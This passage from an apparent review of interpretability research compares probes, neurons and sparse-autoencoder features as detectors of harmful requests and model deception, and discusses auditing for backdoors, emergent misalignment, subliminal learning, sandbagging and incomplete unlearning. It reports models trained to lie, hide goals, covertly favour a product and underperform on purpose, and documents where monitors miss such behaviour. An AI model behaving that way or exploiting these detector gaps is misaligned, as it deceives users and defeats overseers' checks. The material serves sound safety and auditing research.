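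In a test with 22 participants, each component or neuron came with two rows of images, one ordered along the direction and the other shuffled. Participants had to pick the row with a coherent progression. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. In most layers, removing the components with the highest variance also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the same number of high-variance neurons. That comparison favours components, since 42 of them contain far more of the activity than 42 neurons do. Removing equal amounts of variance would be fairer.

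In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with directions from *dictionary learning*, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. In three online experiments with 481 participants, people looked at the images that most activated a neuron or a learned direction, then tried to recognize the common pattern in new images. They did better with the learned directions in both image classifiers tested, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 looked easier to understand than VGG16 only when the researchers used learned directions.

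In AlexNet, individual neurons seem to match concepts much better than random directions do, but worse than well-chosen directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared AlexNet's neurons with random rotations of the same layer. A rotation keeps all the information and changes only the directions along which researchers read it. After a complete rotation, 80% fewer distinct concepts matched a single direction. In BERT, however, random directions produced lists of top examples as coherent as the neurons' lists, which suggests that the advantage of neurons varies between networks or depends on the test.

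Of these comparisons, only Dey's removal test changed what the network did. Colin's experiments measured how coherent the images looked.

### Decodable and used

The main objection to decoding is that the decoder may find information that the network never uses. Researchers add the decoder from outside the network and fit its weights to their own labels. Bowers cites and agrees with Bruno Rossion and Jessica Taubert, who criticized Chang and Tsao's work because a linear classifier can succeed with units that are unimportant for the function it is supposed to explain. Cells in the eye show why this is true in general. Together they contain all the information a person can see about a face, but nobody would conclude that the eye recognizes people.

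Limiting the decoder to a weighted sum helps a little, because a later unit in the network could compute the same sum, but it doesn't show that any later unit does. Information can also be decodable simply because it correlates with something the network needs for its task. For example, a decoder can probably predict the weather from the activations of a network trained to detect outdoor scenes.

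*Control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, test whether a decoder's success comes from the activations or from the decoder's ability to memorize. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations encode parts of speech. They train one decoder on the real labels. They then give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train a second decoder of the same design on those labels. The random labels have no structure, so the second decoder can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with each word. If the first decoder scores 97%, that is weak evidence that the model organizes words by part of speech when the second scores 95%, and much stronger evidence when the second scores 60%.

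Gerken's team used a control with a similar purpose. They shifted the neural recording in time relative to the film and ran the decoder again. The shift preserves the slow changes within each but breaks the connection between them. The decoder's scores on the original data stayed well above its scores on the shifted data. Controls like these rule out some ways for a decoder to succeed without a real connection to the concept, but they don't test whether the network uses the information the decoder found.

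For that, researchers have to change the activity and observe the behaviour. They can erase the decoded direction by subtracting the part of the activation vector $a$ that lies along the weights $w$,

$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which makes the decoder's sum zero for every input. Or they can push the activity along a direction and see whether the network behaves as if the concept had appeared. Anthropic's replacement of "spider" with "ant" inside Claude is a good example. The researchers could say in advance exactly how the answer should change, so a general disturbance of the network is an unlikely explanation.

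The best direction for reading a concept may be a bad one for changing it. In the example with neurons A and B, the decoder computes $A - B$, so a push along its weights would raise A and lower B. But the concept never affects B, and the push would put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach. The average difference between examples with and without the concept is a better direction here because it changes only A. Erasing $A - B$ would also leave some of the concept behind. Both neurons would end up with the value $n + c/2$, from which a new decoder could still extract a weaker signal.

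An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret unless researchers train a new decoder on the altered activity. If the new decoder can still find the concept, the network might be using what remains. If it can't, and the behaviour hasn't changed, the network probably didn't depend on the concept for that task. When an intervention does have an effect, researchers also need to compare it with changes to the activity of the same size in random directions, since any large enough change will alter what a network does.

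Whether decoding is enough depends on the purpose. A probe trained to detect deception can be useful even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads, as long as the link between that direction and deception holds for new inputs. Explaining why the model deceived a user, or stopping it by editing its activations, requires an intervention to test whether the model uses the direction. In human patients, the equivalent experiment would mean setting the firing of hundreds of individual neurons to chosen values, which the electrodes in these studies can't do. Almost all the evidence for population codes in the human brain is therefore about what can be decoded.

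## Building a detector for harmful or deceptive behaviour

A company may want an alarm that goes off when a user asks its model for something harmful, or when the model lies to a user. The alarm could use the model's activations in one of three ways, by monitoring a single unit with a promising label, monitoring a few sparse autoencoder features, or applying a linear probe to the whole activation. It can rely on any information that can be decoded from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information. Most of the evidence favours the probe, although probes for deception miss more cases than you would expect from their headline scores.

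### What each detector needs

Neurons are already part of the model, so someone who trusts a neuron's label can start monitoring it without labelled examples or a second network. Sparse autoencoder features require a trained *dictionary*, the learned set of features. The company can then choose features by their labels, or use labelled examples to select and weight a few of them, a method called sparse probing. A linear probe needs labelled examples but no dictionary. Harmful requests are fairly easy to collect and label, but lies are harder because someone has to establish that the model believed something else.

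Any of these detectors needs to be tested on labelled examples, because the company wants to take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. That is the coverage claim, which top examples don't test. In the invented example, the deception unit missed half of the deception passages.

Real features have the same problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test that generates new texts similar to the ones that activate a feature, then checks whether the feature responds to them. People could not tell the new texts from the real ones, but many features with clear meanings responded poorly. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider. A likely reason is that a wider autoencoder divides a concept among more specialised features that each cover less of it. If so, a company that trained a wider autoencoder to get a cleaner deception feature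 might get one that misses more deception. The test is also an easy test of coverage, because the new texts resemble those the feature already responds to.

### Harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways to detect harmful requests. They expected linear probes to perform best on familiar data and sparse autoencoder features to perform best on new kinds of prompt. They thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one with thousands of weights.

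They used Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the detectors *out of distribution*, meaning on a different kind of data from the training data. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and included new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

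The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and over 0.999 out of distribution. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training set. A combination of about 20 features was nearly perfect in distribution but clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

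The features did help the linear probe perform best, though, by revealing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and they think the linear probe would otherwise have learned them too.

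A detector can also rank examples almost perfectly and still raise too many false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in one independent set. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. A probe trained on a base model did keep a similar AUC on two of its successors, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. A rotation of that size removes only about 18% of a probe's signal, which helps explain the similar AUC.

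Sparse autoencoders could do unusually badly on harmful intent, so tests on other subjects are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected whichever of several methods did best on validation data, then applied it to new data. Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the choices should improve results if the probes are ever the right tool. With plenty of training data, this procedure selected them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team found no meaningful improvement when they made data scarce, made one answer rare, or corrupted some of the labels.

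They also changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating it, and ordinary logistic regression generalised better on average, partly because the sparse autoencoder probes used irrelevant features. For detecting the phrase "living room", the eight features that best separated the training examples included one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024, but removing features did not help on every task. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that sparse autoencoders repeatedly showed promising advantages, which disappeared once the researchers had looked hard for a strong alternative.

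More recent work has not reversed these results. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes to detect lies from either Gemma 2 27B's activations or its sparse autoencoder features. The AUCs of the two logistic probes differed by at most 0.05 on each of four kinds of lie. But on three of the four, both AUCs were about 0.5 or lower, which is no better than chance, so it hardly mattered which probe was used.

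*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both methods can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A sparse autoencoder fails on the missing pair even when it is trained with the right answers. Sparse coding succeeds because it searches for the few features that best reproduce each input, instead of computing their strengths in a single pass. The toy example does not show whether sparse coding would produce a better detector in a large model.

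### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

If $e$ is the error in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation $a$, then $a = \sum_i f_i d_i + e$, and a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot a = \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e.$$

A detector built from features cannot use the last term. Smith and colleagues measured the effect by training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The AUC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. On the new prompts, the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rose from under 0.1% to about 5%. The autoencoder had discarded information that helped detect the new jailbreaks but made little difference on the familiar ones.

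Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of this error, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The predictable part probably includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned, so a larger dictionary should reduce it. In the middle layers, the rest stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token was unchanged. Larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

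When the researchers put reconstructions back into the model, both halves of the error increased the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable half isn't just harmless noise. A company therefore can't count on a larger dictionary to recover everything its detector might need.

Training the dictionary on more relevant text helps somewhat. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones, and that less of that error was linearly predictable. At DeepMind, further training on chat data reduced the loss of AUC on new prompts from 0.048 to 0.039. Searching more carefully for the right features seems to help less. When Engels and colleagues tried this with existing dictionaries, the unpredictable error fell only slightly, which is a reason for caution about the toy result for sparse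 coding.

The company can at least calculate the error for each input. If the error is unusually large, an inactive deception feature should be less reassuring.

### How often deception probes fail

A harmful request is visible in the prompt, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known probe for deception in 2025, using activations from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they called for honesty. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones (its *false-positive rate*). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

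A high AUC can hide this kind of failure, as *AgentDecept* (2026) shows for AI agents that falsify something while using tools. Its probe had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-positive rate. If the scores for honest and deceptive cases were normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with that AUC would catch about 71% at the same false-positive rate. Some honest turns must therefore have scored very high, although the comparison is rough because the paper set the threshold on single turns and counted catches over whole runs. The probe also read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed Gemini's transcripts, so it could detect signs of deception in the transcripts but had no access to Gemini's own activations.

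The last column of the table shows what would happen if one response in 1,000 were deceptive and each rate applied to single responses.

| Probe | False-positive rate | Deception caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as first reported | 1% | 96% or more | about 9% |
| The same, after the correction | 1% | 73.2% | 7% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 2% | 56.8% | 3% |
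| The same, with a stricter threshold | 1% | 18.9% | 2% |

Even the best of these detectors would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. That could be acceptable if a second, more intensive check reviews each alarm, but there would be too many false alarms to justify blocking responses automatically.

Probes can also rate a new kind of lie as more honest than honest answers. In one test that Moustafa and colleagues used, models under pressure falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. In Mistral Small 3.1, a logistic probe trained on outright fabrications had an AUC of about 0.13 on these denials, meaning that it scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in about 87% of pairs. A probe trained on examples from the same test reached 0.95, so the information needed to detect the lies was available. Reversing the first probe's scores would also have worked,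 but knowing to do so would have required labelled examples.

The researchers conclude that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect overclaiming. Such a probe would flag fabrications, which claim too much, but get denials of knowledge backwards, because they claim too little. The researchers also found that training on lies of omission worked best on this test, which fits this explanation.

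*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the type of deception first and training a probe for it. The best universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type afterwards improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because a company won't always know which type of deception to expect.

### When a feature labelled "deception" stays silent

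Two studies from 2025 tested labelled features while models played games that reward lying, and their results seem to disagree. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret role and had other players ask about it. All 38 models lied at least once. Most of the features they found with labels about deception in Gemma 2's sparse autoencoder were inactive during the lies, but a feature labelled as being about secrecy responded reliably. The study is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models.

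In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a game in which impostors hide among ordinary crew members. They first looked for features that separated honest from dishonest answers to factual questions, then tested these features in the game. The best one, whose label was about promoting honesty, distinguished impostors from crew with an AUC of 0.967. A feature for acts of deception scored 0.851. Four others scored 0.5, the same as a feature that never responds. Another, labelled "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness", scored 0.182, so it was more active for the crew. The researchers suggest that it may respond when a speaker analyses deception, as crew members do when they discuss who is lying.

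The studies disagree largely because they chose features differently. DeLeeuw's team chose features by their labels, while Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose them by how they responded to labelled examples. Both studies suggest that a feature's label alone is a poor guide to whether it detects deception. But impostors and crew also have different instructions and available actions, so some of the successful features may have detected the player's role rather than deception.

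A miss like those in *The Secret Agenda* could have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

**The label may be wrong.** The top examples from ordinary text will mostly be passages *about* deception, such as news stories and novels, so a feature can respond to that subject and not to the model's own lying. To check, a researcher can collect known lies and look for another feature that responds to them, as the secrecy feature did.

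**The concept may be spread over many features.** No single feature detects it, but a combination does, as with harmful intent in the DeepMind experiment. DeLeeuw and colleagues offer another possible example. In a test about insider trading, the overall pattern of unlabelled feature activity separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the most distinctive features were about subjects such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so these features may have shown only that the model was trading. A better check is to compare the best single feature, the best 20 and a full linear probe on a new type of lie.

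**The model may not represent what it is doing as deception.** A model told to win a game may treat a bluff as part of its role. A model trained to give a false answer may have come to believe it or may produce it automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that the models' beliefs differed from their statements. So a detector that finds no lie in such a model could be correct.

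This last explanation could be given for any failed detector, so it needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector. Cooney's team trained 13 models that reasoned in writing about their hidden behaviour before denying it to the user, which makes it hard to argue that the models didn't know their denials were false. Existing detectors still did no better than chance, with a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly) of 0.50 and 0.52. A new probe reached 0.65.

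Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) then did much better on some of the same models in *Telling FIBS*, so many of those misses were probably due to flaws in the detectors. They trained more flexible probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. After a model had denied having a hidden goal, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight models. But comparing how likely the model was to give each answer worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, so the company could have used those probabilities to detect these lies.

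One of the eight models gives the best evidence that the same denial can be a lie in one setting and not in another. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. If so, the probe was right in both settings, but a company that tested only the free version would have cleared a model that misleads its business customers.

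Their explanation for another miss is less secure. The probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers infer that, without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the goal. Yet they had kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the model's written reasoning, which suggests that the model had some awareness. They removed that reasoning before applying the probe, so the model may no longer have had that awareness when it was tested.

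If the company mainly wants to prevent harm, it can avoid part of this problem by training its detector on harmful acts, whatever the model believes about them. This approach won't work if the company needs to know whether the model is hiding something.

### What single units can still do

A labelled unit is useful when there are no examples to train a probe on. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to find models that were deliberately underperforming. In one such model, a feature for the assistant admitting that its information might be incorrect was more active during capability tests than in ordinary chat. Noticing this required no labelled examples of underperformance. The researchers call the difference weak evidence, and they disagree about how much the features would have helped the auditors. Anthropic has also built detectors from individual neurons, which the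 next section covers.

Units are also easier to inspect than a probe with thousands of weights, and inspection can reveal a shortcut. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used such inspection to improve probes, but with principal components instead of single units. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, and it transferred badly to other kinds of deception. A language model then read the eight examples that most activated each component and the eight that least activated it, and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 components with the best ratings and trained a new probe only on those.

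The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading. A search that used labelled reports reached 0.929, so reading the examples closed 78% of the gap. It closed only 25% of the gap on deliberate underperformance, where the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.662. The experiment used one model and one source of training data, but it shows that reading top examples can help researchers decide which directions a probe should rely on. DeepMind's question-mark feature served a similar purpose, and Kantamneni and colleagues found such shortcuts without an autoencoder, by reading the texts that most activated the probe.

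A company with a few thousand labelled requests should start with a linear probe, check its highest-scoring examples for shortcuts, and set the threshold on its own honest traffic. A company with no labels can start with a unit, have people check what it flags, and train a probe on the confirmed cases. The company also has to look for examples that the unit didn't flag, or the probe may learn to miss the same things.

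## Searching a model for hidden traits and knowledge

Training a deception probe means deciding in advance to look for deception, but an auditor who checks a model before its release often doesn't know what to look for. The model might favour one company's products, behave maliciously after training on bad data, or retain knowledge that its developer tried to remove. The auditor could read the strongest responses of each unit in the model and look for anything alarming, but finding nothing would not show that the model has no hidden trait.

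### What a clean search proves

That conclusion depends on three conditions. Some of the auditor's texts must bring the trait out, the units examined must include those that carry it, and at least one of those units must carry enough of it for the top examples to reveal it. Suppose these conditions have chances of 60%, 80% and 50%, each given that the earlier ones hold, and that the auditor never overlooks a list that reveals the trait. The search's *power*, the chance that it finds a trait the model has, is then $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 24\%$.

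If $p$ is the probability of a trait before the search, $\pi$ is the power, and $f$ is the share of trait-free models that the search wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{clean search}) = \frac{p(1-\pi)}{p(1-\pi) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $p = 10\%$, $\pi = 24\%$ and no false alarms, a clean search lowers the probability only to 7.8%.

Input coverage is hardest to get when the model has a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger occurs in one passage in a million, a sample of a million passages has about a 37% chance of missing it. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text. The units that respond to it would then seem silent, like cells in a patient who was never shown the picture they respond to.

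*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye et al., 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by *steering*, or adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. One vector, built from six general questions that Anthropic had used in an earlier probe for backdoored models, worked no better than random vectors. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. The experiment tested whether steering could switch off a backdoor, not whether it could find one, so it is only indirect evidence about searching.

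Covering every unit is easier, at least for neurons. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports the model's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed.

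This search covered every MLP neuron but only one prompt, so it could easily miss a neuron that matters in other conversations. It also shows that a search can produce many false alarms, such as a smallpox persona that nobody had planted in Qwen3-8B. The pushes were very large, with the strongest adding a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical activity in the residual stream. Pushes of that size in random directions might also produce some strange identities. Even a complete list of MLP neurons leaves out the attention blocks, and a list of sparse autoencoder features leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

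The localisation condition fails if the trait is spread thinly over hundreds of units whose top examples all look unremarkable. But even a change in a single unit may not show up in its top examples. Suppose *finetuning* (further training on a smaller dataset) raises a unit's activation by the same amount on every input. The inputs keep the same order, so the top examples stay the same, however much the extra activation changes the model's behaviour.

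### A villain that was already there

The best-studied hidden change is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that when they finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

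To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared it with the original.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training.
2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They kept the top 1,000.
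3. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making it incoherent. Pushing the finetuned models the other way along these features reduced their misalignment.
4. Only then did they interpret the ten features, largely from their top examples.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, and measuring that increase took only one prompt.

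The autoencoder learned its features from text that GPT-4o processed before the finetuning, so the toxic persona feature was already in the harmless model. An auditor searching that model's features for alarming top examples would have found it too. Any model trained on a lot of fiction probably has units for villains, so this kind of search will usually find something alarming, and finding such a unit is hardly evidence that the model behaves like a villain. The useful evidence was that the feature became more active on ordinary questions after the finetuning.

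Top examples still helped the researchers explain the features, but only when they read long passages. Many features tracked a property of a whole passage and activated on tokens with no obvious connection to that property. Many tools display only a short snippet around the token that activates a feature most strongly, and such snippets could have made the toxic persona feature look meaningless.

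Later work has found similar results in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful finetuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and mostly found stories about villains and domination.

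*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier finding that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. The paper itself extracts the relevant set of directions from a model before anyone has made it misaligned, and compares the effects of changing them with the effects of changing random directions. This is better evidence of a pre-existing cause than a direction measured in an already misaligned model, which might only describe the result of the misalignment.

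Emergent misalignment is partly localised in terms of features, because one feature can turn much of the behaviour on or off. But different features had different effects. The toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, while a satire feature did make it less accurate. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any finetuned model. The misalignment is also distributed across neurons, since a feature is a direction that may involve a large part of a layer.

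The toxic persona feature also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became measurable at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems, which also scored 0% on the test.

Wang and colleagues say their audit was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a brief, narrow finetuning. They also tried ranking features without that knowledge, using only the finetuning data instead of the test prompts, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. An auditor might have recognised them in that list, but picking out the features that cause misbehaviour still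 required a test for that misbehaviour.

### A love of cats that passed through numbers

An auditor with access to a model's training data can read that data as well as examine the model's units, but *subliminal learning* makes reading the data a weak safeguard. In these experiments, a teacher model with some trait generates data on an unrelated subject, and researchers then finetune a student model on that data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original work, in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. Students finetuned only on these numbers sometimes expressed a love of cats as well.

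*Beyond Owls* (2026) notes that a preference for owls transfers when teacher and student derive from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This is probably because the numbers carry small statistical signs of the teacher's state, which pass on the preference only if the student's internal organisation is similar. Researchers have found this transfer in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small versions of Qwen and Gemma. The title of the LoRA paper attributes it to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its finetuning service, so outsiders can't easily check whether that explanation also covers the GPT models.

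*Beyond Owls* reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can pass from teacher to student, as well as simple traits such as a favourite animal. To test capabilities, the researchers used 50,000 examples to train a teacher to imitate a small random network with 420 parameters, then finetuned a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to everyday instructions. A trait can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures, for each of a teacher's traits, how much more likely the student becomes to give each possible answer, and finds that the student often moves towards a related trait. An auditor who knew that a teacher's favourite colour was emerald and tested the student only for emerald could therefore miss what the student had learned.

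Although nobody can see the trait in the numbers, it left a clear trace in the one such model that Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues examined. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a finetuned model and its original. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer,

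$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_x \left( h_j^{\text{finetuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x) \right),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of text $x$. They then translated this average into words, partly by inserting it into the model and reading off the tokens it predicted. For the model trained on a cat lover's numbers, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with the average difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cat café.

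Averaging can detect shifts that are too small to notice on any one text. If the difference for one unit varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, a constant shift of 0.1 is invisible in a single comparison, but the average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 0.01. The words come from the combined shifts of all the units in the layer. The cat trait was invisible in the training data and distributed over the units, but the researchers could read it by comparing the two models. A constant shift like this also leaves a unit's top examples unchanged.

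The team tested the method on 33 *model organisms*, which are models finetuned to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. An AI agent tried to work out what each model had learned, and a grader compared the agent's answer with the known peculiarity.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Broad purpose identified | Detailed or nearly complete answer |
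|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The researchers think these models were unusually easy to read. Every example in a narrow dataset is about the same thing, so a model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. When the researchers removed the average difference, models got worse at predicting their finetuning data, and two out of three got better at predicting other text. Adding one piece of ordinary text for every ten finetuning examples weakened the trace a lot, and with equal amounts of each, the agent usually failed. The broad finetuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. This method could easily miss a trait that a model acquired during normal training.

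### Anthropic's search with neurons

The methods described so far required a sparse autoencoder or an average over a whole layer. In the second of their posts from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap asked how much an auditor could do with the model's own neurons. They selected neurons in open models using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with each neuron's output. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the selection.

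A single neuron can be used both to detect a context and to steer the model. Its activation indicates that the context it responds to is present, and adding its output vector by hand pushes the model the way the neuron normally would. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which agrees with the earlier comparisons between single units and trained probes. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

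These results are encouraging for someone searching for an unknown trait. Trained classifiers are better detectors, but an auditor can't collect the labelled examples needed to train one without knowing what the trait is. The steering result also bears on the use claim, because a neuron picked by its top examples, description and output changed the model's behaviour. But the researchers chose these neurons to detect or produce something they had already specified, so the results don't show that reading neurons at random would reveal a trait nobody had thought of.

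The second half of the post is closer to a real search. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model, using model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights, which helped an auditor discover what the finetuning had added. Working from the weights requires a copy of the base model, but it helps with backdoors because the auditor doesn't need to come across the trigger first.

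They also concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. This fits the persona features, which existed before anyone finetuned the model to misbehave. An auditor may therefore be able to understand the planted behaviour by reading what the changed neurons did in the base model, where researchers can study them on ordinary text. But each neuron's top examples may look equally harmless in both versions, so the auditor has to compare the two models to find the changed neurons before reading their examples.

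### Knowledge that stays after unlearning

Some developers use *unlearning* to make a model forget hazardous information. They train it further on text about the subject until it fails questions it used to answer. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through several kinds of unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

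A test score can't distinguish these outcomes, because a model gives the same wrong answer whether it has lost a fact or still has it but no longer uses it. Neuron activity can be ambiguous in the same way. If the neurons that normally express a fact are inactive on questions about it, the fact may be gone, or another part of the model may be suppressing it. Shone and Dunlap describe the mechanism behind the unlearning that generalized as resembling a backdoor, which suggests that the model detects the hazardous subject and then behaves differently.

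Models also recall a fact through several paths, as Shone and Dunlap found in their other post, so a developer who checked only one neuron and found it inactive could wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the fact. The knowledge here was distributed but readable, and the researchers found it by tracing how each method lowered the score and checking whether the facts were still there. Hidden knowledge is a more serious problem than a low score suggests for a company that releases a model's weights, because the company can no longer control what other people do to the model.

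### A procedure for searching

These cases suggest an order of work for an auditor who has access to a model's activations.

**Comparing models.** If an earlier version of the model exists, investigators can rank units by how much their activations on ordinary text differ between the two versions, and start with those that changed most. In the OpenAI study, this narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 before anyone interpreted any. After long or varied training, a dictionary learned from the old model may not describe the new one well. One alternative is a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

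For each unit that changed, researchers should read long passages from every level of activation and from several kinds of text, in both models. Changes in a feature such as the toxic persona may consist of moderate responses to ordinary questions, which a list of top examples leaves out.

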